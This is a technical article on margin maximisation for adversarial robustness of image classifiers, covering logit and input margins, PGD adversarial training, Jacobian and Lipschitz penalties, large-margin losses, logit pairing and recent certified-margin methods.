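# Margin maximisation for adversarial robustness: MMA training and the maximum margin regulariser (MMR)

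## Margins, robust balls and adversarial attacks

Margin maximisation is a way of training classifiers, mostly neural networks that label images, to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. An ordinary network may correctly name the animal in a photograph, then give a different answer after a change to the pixels that no viewer would notice. This happens when the photograph lies close to the surface that separates two classes in the space of all possible images, and the change moves it across. Margin maximisation tries to push that surface away from the training examples.

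Two methods maximise the margin directly. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) introduced the maximum margin regulariser (MMR), which uses the exact geometry of ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which trains on the smallest change to each example that fools the network.

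### Scores, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier for $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers from an input $x$, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. These are its scores, or logits, and its prediction is the class with the highest one. For an example whose true class is $y$, the logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$m(x,y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

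It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The points where it equals zero form the decision boundary of class $y$. (Ding and colleagues work with the negative of this quantity, the "logit margin loss".)

An adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies very close to a correctly classified one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described them in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They framed the search as a minimisation problem, looking for the smallest change that turns the prediction into a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They could solve this only approximately, with a general-purpose numerical optimiser, yet they found a visually near-identical adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Random changes are far less harmful. On MNIST, a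 standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) caused all of them to be misclassified. A classifier can therefore appear stable under random noise even when its decision boundary is very close to the input, in a direction that only a search will find.

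### Norms and the input margin

Whether a change $\delta$ to the input counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel of an image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps at once, while an L1 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole allowed change on a few pixels.

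Each norm has a dual norm, which measures how fast a linear function can change per unit of movement. For a weight vector $w$,

$$\|w\|_q = \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le 1} \langle w, \delta \rangle, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The L2 norm is its own dual, and the L1 and L-infinity norms are dual to each other. If an attacker can move every coordinate by up to 1, they raise the score most by moving each one by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of the weight vector.

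The input margin, or simply the margin, of a correctly classified example is the length of the shortest change that makes the classifier wrong:

$$d(x,y) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x+\delta) \ge f_y(x+\delta).$$

The $\delta$ that attains the minimum is the shortest successful perturbation. No shorter change succeeds, so the decision is constant inside the ball of radius $d(x,y)$ around $x$. Any ball with a constant decision is a robust ball, and the margin is the radius of the largest one. Croce and colleagues also require $x+\delta$ to be a valid input, for instance an image with pixels between 0 and 1. Dropping that condition allows more changes, so it can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, and the result is a lower bound on the margin with the condition.

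The logit margin and the input margin have the same sign and are zero at the same points, but they measure different things. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that the logit margin is a gap between network outputs, while the input margin is a distance in the input space. A larger logit margin need not mean a larger input margin.

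### The linear case

For a linear classifier there is an exact conversion between the two. Take two classes, and let $\langle w, x \rangle + b$ be the score of the true class minus the score of the other, so that $w$ is the difference of their weight vectors. A change $\delta$ reaches the boundary when $\langle w, x+\delta \rangle + b = 0$, that is, when $\langle w, \delta \rangle = -(\langle w, x \rangle + b)$. Hölder's inequality limits what a change of given length can achieve: $|\langle w, \delta \rangle| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p$. Hence

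$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{|\langle w, x \rangle + b|}{\|w\|_q},$$

and some $\delta$ always attains equality. The margin of a correctly classified point is its logit margin divided by the dual norm of the weight difference.

With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the logit margin is $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$. The distance to the boundary depends on the norm:

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Margin | Nearest boundary point |
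| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| L-infinity | 7 | 20/7, about 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| L1 | 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |

In L2, the shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to $w$. In L-infinity, both coordinates decrease by the same amount. In L1, only the second coordinate changes, because it has the larger weight. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten would raise the logit margin to 200 but leave all three distances unchanged.

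With more than two classes, Croce and colleagues take the minimum of this ratio over all the other classes. The nearest boundary need not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. For example, the boundary with a class that scores 3 points lower is at distance 1 if the weight difference has dual norm 3, while the boundary with a class that scores only 2 points lower is at distance 2 if the dual norm is 1.

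The linear formula also explains much of the original surprise about adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that when each of $n$ inputs may move by $\epsilon$ and the average weight has size $m$, the score can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves further. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after the worst L-infinity change of size 0.25. That attack is exact for a linear model, so almost every digit had a margin of 0.25 or less.

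### Why deep networks admit only bounds

A ReLU network consists of linear layers with units between them that pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear function and the closed form applies. But the pattern changes as the input moves, so an exact search over a network with $n$ units may have to examine up to $2^n$ linear sub-problems, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes.

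Researchers do not expect to find an efficient general method for verifying ReLU networks. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the exact solver of that name, classed the verification of even simple properties of these networks as NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that NP-hardness already holds for networks with one layer. Approximation is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ of the L1 margin of a network with $n$ neurons. The hard cases do not seem to depend on unusual settings of the weights. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites a result by Soltanalian that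 exact verification stays hard after random noise has perturbed every weight and bias.

These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. This was possible partly because many units stay on, or stay off, for every input within the radius, so the solver does not need to search both cases for them. For one MNIST classifier and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that none existed for the rest. But networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

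When the exact margin is too hard to compute, an attack can bound it from above and a certificate can bound it from below. An attack searches for a misclassified point near $x$, and the margin is at most the distance to any such point it finds. A failed attack gives no bound, because the search may have missed a misclassified point nearby. A certificate is a proof that no input within some radius $r$ of $x$ changes the decision, so the margin is at least $r$. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as certifying that the distance to the boundary is at least some $\epsilon$. Failing to certify a radius does not show that the margin is smaller than that radius, because the proof method may be too loose.

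The same holds for a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated radius. It can only overstate the true figure, while the share of correctly classified inputs with a certificate can only understate it. Relying on attacks alone has misled researchers before. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) recall in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that later attacks broke seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Researchers therefore now use fixed sets of strong attacks such as AutoAttack.

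Carlini and colleagues measured how much a strong gradient-based attack overestimates the minimum adversarial distance. They used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for Reluplex to find the true minimum distance to a chosen wrong label. In the L-infinity cases that the solver finished, the true distance was on average about 12% shorter than the one the attack found. In many instances it was 30% or 40% shorter, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The average gap is reassuring, but the larger individual gaps are less so, and results from such a small network may not hold for larger ones.

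### PGD and fixed-radius adversarial training

The standard attack within a fixed radius is projected gradient descent (PGD). It is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's own weights and gradients. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point in the L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ and repeat the step

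$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the ball. Each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. On sample images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, while conceding that it does not rule out isolated worse points.

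Fixed-radius adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a $\delta$ that raises the loss on each example, and an ordinary gradient step on the weights then lowers the loss at the perturbed inputs. The radius $\epsilon$ is the same for every example. The CIFAR-10 experiment used $\epsilon = 8$ (on the 0–255 pixel scale) with 7 steps of size 2. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, against 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. Both attacks were run on the same network, so the drop comes from the stronger attack, which gives a tighter upper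 bound on the network's robust accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues proved, on a small scale, that such training moves the boundary and does more than make the attack fail. They trained their small network this way and compared it with the original on the 35 pairs of image and target label for which Reluplex finished on both networks. The mean minimum L-infinity distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

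### One radius for every example

The weak point is the choice of $\epsilon$, which Ding and colleagues call arbitrary in general, because practitioners pick a value on the assumption that changes within it are imperceptible, and later studies found that this does not hold consistently for commonly used values. A radius that is too small leaves the model without robustness, while one that is too large reduces its accuracy. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme loss of accuracy in low-capacity networks, which learned under PGD training to predict one fixed class for every input, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

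No single value is likely to suit all examples, because some lie closer than others to examples of another class. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart. If the classifier gets both right, their robust balls cannot overlap, so their margins add up to at most $D$. An ambiguous digit with a near neighbour in another class therefore cannot have a large margin under an accurate classifier, while a clear and isolated one may. There is also a limit to how large a value can work for all images at once. As Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on a 0–1 scale can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

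Fixed-radius training uses the same $\epsilon$ for an ambiguous digit as for a clear one. That radius may be too large for the ambiguous digit to be classified robustly and too small for the clear one, since the loss covers perturbations only up to $\epsilon$ even where the boundary could move much further out. Xu and colleagues similarly object that a preset radius does not account for how vulnerable each point is and leaves it unclear whether training enlarges the margins of the points that most need it. MMR and MMA both train on a distance specific to each example, up to a ceiling that the user sets. The practical difficulty is then estimating that distance quickly enough to do so at every training step.

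## Estimating the margin from logit margins and Jacobians

The closed form for linear classifiers suggests a cheap estimate for any differentiable network: replace the network by its linear approximation at the input, and compute the distance to the boundary of that approximation. Write $g_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x)$ for the gap between the true class and a competing class $j$. A small change $\delta$ alters this gap by about $\langle \nabla g_j(x), \delta \rangle$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the input. Setting the approximate gap to zero and applying the linear formula gives

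$$\tilde d(x,y) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}.$$

With two classes, the estimated margin is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of its input gradient. The difference of gradients replaces the difference of weight vectors in the formula for a linear classifier. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula for every p-norm with $p \ge 1$ and builds a training loss on it. The paper notes that Huang and colleagues derived the formula independently in 2015. The estimate needs one forward pass and one backward pass per competing class, and no search.

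The rows of the network's Jacobian $J(x)$ are the gradients of the $K$ logits. Each denominator in the margin estimate is the norm of a difference between two rows, and in L2 it is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of $J(x)$. A Jacobian penalty therefore acts on the denominator. A logit-margin penalty acts on the numerator, and a large-margin loss such as that of Elsayed and colleagues acts on the ratio.

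### Rescaling the logits

A penalty on the numerator or the denominator alone can improve without any gain in robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a constant $c > 0$ changes every logit $f_k$ to $c f_k$. Every gap $g_j$ keeps its sign at every input, so the predictions, decision boundaries and input margins stay the same. But the logit margin is multiplied by $c$ and the squared norm of the Jacobian by $c^2$. Any $c > 1$ therefore improves a penalty on small logit margins, and any $c < 1$ improves a Jacobian penalty, while $c$ cancels in the ratio.

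The linear example from the previous section, with $w = (3,4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3,4)$, gives these values in L2:

| Scale $c$ | Logit margin | Gradient norm | Input margin | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 4 | about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 4 | about $10^{-87}$ |

The last column is the standard classification loss, $\log\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{f_j(x) - f_y(x)}\right)$. It rises as the logits of a correctly classified example shrink, so it stops a Jacobian penalty from shrinking them to nothing. In a simple case the two terms together even favour a larger margin. Take one example with two classes, logit margin $m$ and gradient norm $G$, and give the Jacobian penalty a weight $\lambda$. After rescaling by $c$, the objective is $\log(1 + e^{-cm}) + \lambda c^2 G^2$. Substituting $s = cm$ for the rescaled logit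 margin and $\tilde d = m/G$ for the estimated input margin turns this into

$$\log(1 + e^{-s}) + \lambda \frac{s^2}{\tilde d^{\,2}}.$$

For every positive $s$, the sum decreases as $\tilde d$ increases. Once the scale is optimal, training can lower the objective further only by raising the estimated margin. On a full training set, all examples share one scale, so this holds only approximately.

Support vector machines, the classical maximum-margin linear classifiers, fix the scale of $w$ and $b$ by requiring $|\langle w, x \rangle + b| \ge 1$ at every training point, with equality at the closest ones, as Elsayed and colleagues show. The smallest L2 margin is then $1/\|w\|_2$, so maximising it is the same as minimising $\|w\|_2$. Shrinking the gradient increases the margin here because the constraint keeps the numerator from falling below 1.

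Cross-entropy does not prevent rescaling in the other direction. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* that scaling up a linear classifier's weights and biases increases every logit gap and lowers the loss without moving any decision boundary. A limit or penalty on the weights can prevent this, but only if it covers every layer that can change the scale. Batch normalisation, a common layer that standardises the activations it receives, can make such a constraint ineffective, because if the weights before it shrink by a factor of ten, the standardisation undoes the change. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) observe in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that such layers cancel the effect of regularising the weight matrices.

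Some methods penalise the input gradient of the loss instead of the gradients of the logits, but rescaling the logits can make this gradient misleading too. The loss gradient is a sum of terms $p_j \nabla (f_j - f_y)$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class $j$. When the logits of a correctly classified example are multiplied by $c$, their gradients grow in proportion to $c$ but the probabilities $p_j$ fall exponentially, so the loss gradient goes to zero as $c$ grows. A tiny loss gradient may therefore only mean that the network is confident. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that the size of this gradient has given researchers a false sense of security.

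### The error of linearisation

The ratio is immune to rescaling, but it is still only an estimate, because it uses the gradient at a single point. Suppose that after a shift $d$ towards the boundary, the logit margin is

$$1 - 0.5d - 0.5d^2.$$

At $d = 0$ the value is 1 and the slope is $-0.5$, so the estimate is $1/0.5 = 2$. But the expression reaches zero at $d = 1$, which is the true margin, and at the estimated distance of 2 the logit margin is $-2$. Curvature in the other direction makes the estimate too small. For $1 - 0.5d + 0.05d^2$, the estimate is again 2, but the true margin is about 2.76.

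A bound on the curvature limits the damage. If the gradient of the gap changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then after a shift of length $r$ the gap is at least $m - Gr - \beta r^2/2$. The margin is therefore at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{G^2 + 2\beta m} - G}{\beta}.$$

In the first example, $m = 1$, $G = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, and the bound gives exactly 1. ReLU networks have no finite $\beta$ because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. For these networks, the estimate is exact if no unit switches before the estimated boundary. Croce and colleagues regard it as at least a good proxy when a unit does switch.

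The error is more serious in training than in measurement, because an optimiser can adjust millions of weights to raise the estimate and may end up with functions that are flat at each training point and steep a short distance away. For example, if the logit margin at distance $d$ is $1 - 0.01d - 10d^2$, the estimate is 100, but the true margin is about 0.32. Ding and colleagues say this reliance on local information is why neither first-order margin estimates nor Lipschitz penalties at the data points had achieved strong robustness when they wrote.

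### Lipschitz constants and guaranteed margins

To turn the estimate into a guarantee, replace the gradient at $x$ by an upper bound on the gradient throughout a neighbourhood. A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz on a region if $|g(u) - g(v)| \le L\|u - v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$ in it. On a ball, the smallest such $L$ for a differentiable function is the largest dual norm that its gradient reaches there. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved that the decision at a correctly classified $x$ cannot change within the radius

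$$\alpha = \max_{R > 0} \min\left\{ \min_{j \neq y} \frac{g_j(x)}{\max_{\|u - x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g_j(u)\|_q}, \; R \right\}.$$

To prove this, suppose that some $\delta$ of length at most $R$ makes the logit of class $j$ equal to that of the true class. Then $g_j$ falls from $g_j(x)$ to 0 along the straight path from $x$ to $x + \delta$. This decrease is the integral of $-\langle \nabla g_j(x + t\delta), \delta \rangle$ for $t$ from 0 to 1, and by Hölder's inequality it is at most $\|\delta\|_p$ times the largest gradient norm in the ball. Dividing by that norm gives the ratio in the formula as a lower bound on $\|\delta\|_p$. The guarantee cannot exceed $R$, because the gradient bound holds only inside the ball. A larger $R$ raises this limit but can also raise the gradient bound, so Hein and Andriushchenko find the best $R$ by binary search.

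In the quadratic example, the steepest slope within distance $R$ is $0.5 + R$. The two terms, $1/(0.5 + R)$ and $R$, are equal at $R \approx 0.78$, so the guaranteed margin is about 0.78, below the true margin of 1. A single slope bound for all shifts up to 2 would have to be 2.5, which would lower the guaranteed margin to 0.4.

A global Lipschitz constant needs computing only once for the whole network, and certifying an input then takes a single division. But Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The steepest transition sets the global constant, even for inputs that lie far from it. A local constant avoids this but requires a new, difficult calculation for every input. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, cite a result by Virmaux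 and Scaman that computing even the global constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with only two layers.

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the guarantees from local and global constants on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, using a smooth version of the ReLU because their theorem assumes continuous gradients. They computed the local constant by bounding how far each hidden unit's slope could change within the ball, and the global one by multiplying the norm of the output weight difference by the largest singular value of the first layer. For unregularised networks, the global guarantee was on average 0.69 times the local one on MNIST and 0.22 times on CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, it was 0.13 times. They expected global constants to be too coarse for deep networks, but their local method did not solve that problem because the computation it needs grows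 rapidly with the number of layers.

### Jacobian and Cross-Lipschitz penalties

The guarantee is large when the gaps between logits are large and their gradients are small near the data. Cross-entropy already enlarges the gaps, so Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty on the gradients, which they call Cross-Lipschitz regularisation:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{j,k} \left\| \nabla (f_j - f_k)(x_i) \right\|_2^2,$$

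where $i$ runs over the $n$ training examples, and $j$ and $k$ each run over all the classes.

For each example, the inner sum divided by $K^2$ equals $2/K$ times the squared size of the Jacobian after subtracting the average row from every row. A plain Jacobian penalty does not subtract this average. Adding the same function to all the logits changes neither the decision nor the cross-entropy, yet it can change the plain penalty, while the Cross-Lipschitz penalty stays the same.

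On MNIST, the penalty improved both the guarantees and the distances an attack needed, compared with weight decay and dropout, at a similar or better test error. For one image of a 1, the attack needed an L2 change of 2.6 after Cross-Lipschitz training, against 1.2 after weight decay and 1.1 after dropout. In their view, the image produced by the 2.6 change was truly between a 1 and an 8. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed, and the guarantees were not significantly better. On German traffic signs, dropout gave clearly better test error, and attacks needed similar distances.

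They also trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. The penalty raised the attack distances by a factor of 2 to 3 over weight decay and dropout, but test error was slightly worse and training was ten times slower. No guarantees were available for networks of this depth, so the only evidence is the attack distances, which are upper bounds on the margin. The attack linearised the network at the input and then searched for a point on the boundary. The true gain in margin could be smaller, because the attack relied on the same gradients that the penalty had flattened.

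In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) studied a different question, how well a network's accuracy carries over from training data to new data. They concluded that a bounded spectral norm of the Jacobian near the training samples is crucial for this, whatever the network's depth or width, and derived a Jacobian penalty from that result. If the spectral norm stays below $B$ throughout a ball around $x$, then the L2 margin is at least $m/(\sqrt{2}B)$ or the radius of the ball, whichever is smaller. A penalty that samples the Jacobian only at $x$ does not guarantee this margin.

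The full Jacobian is also slow to compute with a thousand classes, because it takes one backward pass per class. Khan and colleagues describe a faster method by Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), who penalise the Jacobian norm using random projections. For a random unit vector $v$ with $K$ entries, the average of $\|v^\top J\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$ divided by $K$. One backward pass gives $v^\top J$, so a single projection per step is enough for an unbiased estimate. The penalty still measures the slope only at the data points.

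### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues took the opposite course and trained against a global bound. If the whole vector of logits is $L$-Lipschitz in L2, then no change shorter than

$$\frac{m(x,y)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter a correct decision. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case for a given total change in the logits, in which the true class loses as much as its rival gains.

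They bound $L$ by combining the constants of the individual layers. Constants multiply when one layer feeds into the next and add when a network sums two branches. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which they estimate by repeatedly applying the layer to a vector and renormalising. One such step per training update is enough because the weights change slowly, and it adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch. The method also includes the batch normalisation layers, which earlier penalties had left out.

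To use the bound in training, the user chooses a radius $c$, and the algorithm adds $\sqrt{2}cL$ to every logit except that of the true class before computing the loss. An example then counts as correctly classified only if its logit margin $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}cL$, which is the condition for a certified radius of $c$. Rescaling the logits cannot turn a failed certificate into a valid one, since it multiplies $m$ and $L$ by the same factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless for classification.

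They also measured the sources of looseness in a Lipschitz bound, using a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images. In the ordinary network, the layer-by-layer bound on $L$ was about 40 times the estimated true global constant. Going from the global to the local constant gained only a factor of 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remained between the local bound and the smallest adversarial change they found. After Lipschitz-margin training, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. These figures are estimates, because they took the largest gradients they could find as the true constants, but they suggest that most of the looseness in the ordinary network came from multiplying the layers' worst-case bounds, and that training can remove much of it.

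The median certified L2 radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, an attack on the ordinary network found adversarial changes with a median size of 0.97. The gain is less impressive in L-infinity, where an L2 radius of 1.02 guarantees only $1.02/28 \approx 0.036$ per pixel. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that Kolter and Wong could guarantee an L-infinity radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same network, using a method that needs far more computation.

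A larger test used a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner at several L2 sizes:

| Attack size | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 96.38 | 98.31 | 98.27 | 98.30 |
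| 0.2 | 86.90 | 72.38 | 73.66 | 71.35 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.98 | 20.35 | 17.92 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation also limit the layers' Lipschitz constants, but their results were close to those of weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the difference from their own method to how batch normalisation is handled and to their method also enlarging the logit margins. The attack ran for 100 iterations without random restarts, so the accuracies may be too high. The certified robustness was much weaker, with a radius above 0.029 for just over half of the test images. A changed architecture with $c = 0.1$ raised the median radius above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%.

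### A loss on the estimated distance

Elsayed and colleagues put the first-order ratio directly into the loss. For a target distance $\gamma$, each competing class $j$ contributes

$$\max\left\{0, \; \gamma - \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}\right\},$$

and the loss takes the sum or the maximum over $j$. A correctly classified example pays for the distance by which it falls short of $\gamma$. A misclassified one pays for the distance back to the boundary plus $\gamma$. The same formula can measure distances in the space of a hidden layer, with gradients with respect to that layer's activations, and the best models in their tests applied it at several layers at once.

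Differentiating the ratio exactly would require second derivatives, because the denominator is already a gradient. To save memory and time, Elsayed and colleagues recompute the denominator on every forward pass but treat it as a constant in the backward pass. On MNIST this made little difference to accuracy, but it weakens the protection against rescaling. With the denominator held constant, each update is the same as for a logit-margin loss with a separate weight for each example, so scaling up the logits appears to lower the loss. Recomputing the denominator on the next forward pass cancels this apparent gain, but part of the update has changed the scale of the logits instead of moving the boundary.

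The targets were also far larger than realistic distances. On MNIST, $\gamma$ was 200 or 1,000, although two images with pixels between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart in L2 and 1 apart in L-infinity. If the inputs had that scale, as the sizes of the attacks suggest, no true input margin in either norm could have reached the target. The loss then pushes the estimate up constantly, without the cutoff that a hinge normally provides.

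In the reported results, an MNIST network trained with the best margin loss had 90% accuracy on adversarial examples of size 0.1 made on a different network, compared with 67% for cross-entropy. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy under a one-step white-box attack of size 0.1 rose from 33% to 44%, but each training step took about 1.6 times as long. The loss also helped when training labels were wrong. With 80% of the MNIST training labels random, the L2 version still reached 96.4% accuracy on the test set, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy.

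The tests used attacks that were weak by later standards, namely the one-step fast gradient sign method, its iterated version, and examples transferred from other models. Both white-box attacks follow the local gradient, and a loss that divides by the norm of a local gradient may make that gradient a poor guide to the nearby boundary. Resistance to these attacks improved, but we cannot tell from the tests how much of the improvement came from larger margins.

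### Logit pairing and the limits of gradient attacks

Logit pairing shows how badly this kind of evidence can mislead. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed penalising the difference between the logits of two inputs. Adversarial logit pairing compares an example with an adversarial version of it. The difference $f(x + \delta) - f(x)$ is about $J(x)\delta$, so this resembles a Jacobian penalty in the one direction the attack found. Clean logit pairing compares unperturbed examples, and a related penalty, logit squeezing, shrinks the logits themselves. If the penalties are quadratic, halving all the logits cuts each one to a quarter without moving any decision boundary.

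Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%, which they presented as the state of the art. They also reported that clean logit pairing, which needs no adversarial examples, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

Mosbach and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the apparent robustness of models trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing did not hold up under stronger attacks. Both methods distort the loss surface around the inputs, which makes adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. PGD with default settings missed examples that the same attack found after a grid search over its parameters and many random restarts. Adversarial logit pairing was somewhat more robust, but it did not improve drastically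 on adversarial training alone.

The failure has the same cause as the linearisation error. PGD takes more steps than the first-order estimate, but each step still depends on a local gradient. If training makes those gradients uninformative, the estimated margin and the accuracy under a standard attack can both rise while the true margin stays small. A Lipschitz certificate avoids this weakness because it bounds the slope at every point in the region.

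### Normalised and Lipschitz margins in 2026

Recent work often divides the network into an embedding, which turns the input into a vector of features, and a simple classifier on top. The classifier's margin then has a closed form in the feature space, but the method must still limit how far an attack can move the features. Mousavi and colleagues do this for speech models by first training the embedding to keep its features stable under attack. They then freeze the embedding and fit a linear classifier. Finally, they adjust only the classifier, using a loss that subtracts a smooth version of the normalised margin from the cross-entropy. The normalised margin is the L2 distance from the features to the nearest boundary. Because the classifier is linear, this distance is exact, and rescaling the weights and biases does not change it. An attack cannot change the decision if it moves the features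 by less than this distance.

They tested three speech models on four tasks against perturbations whose L2 norm was about 3% of the signal's. A recording counted as robust only if it withstood four different attacks, including one that directly minimised the normalised margin. Most of the gain came from stabilising the embedding, which raised robust accuracy by 46.4 percentage points on average. The feature-space margin term added another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Full adversarial training for each task raised robust accuracy further, but it has to update the whole network for every new task. On keyword spotting with one of the models, it reached 82.9%, against 67.4% for the two-stage method.

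Khan and colleagues state a theorem linking the two parts of the model. If the classifier is robust within a radius $\epsilon$ in feature space and the embedding is locally $L$-Lipschitz, then the whole model is robust within $\epsilon/L$ in input space. Their classifier compares the features with learned prototypes of each class. To limit $L$, they add Gaussian noise to the training inputs and penalise any pair whose features differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. On MNIST, the combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.20, while all the models without the constraint essentially collapsed. Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical because random samples can miss the steepest directions. Their caution is reasonable, given the large gap between the effects of random and adversarial changes in ordinary networks.

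Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the Lipschitz bound to reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. An adversarial example lies within $\epsilon$ of an input that the network assigns to a different class, so its logit margin is at most a constant times $L\epsilon$. If $L$ is a valid global bound, a detector that rejects every input with a margin that small will catch every such attack, but a loose bound makes it reject many clean inputs too. Zhang and colleagues consider the available global bounds vacuous for standard pretrained networks and use a local estimate instead. On a CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every tested attack within the allowed size, and 62–82% of these rejections were formally certified.

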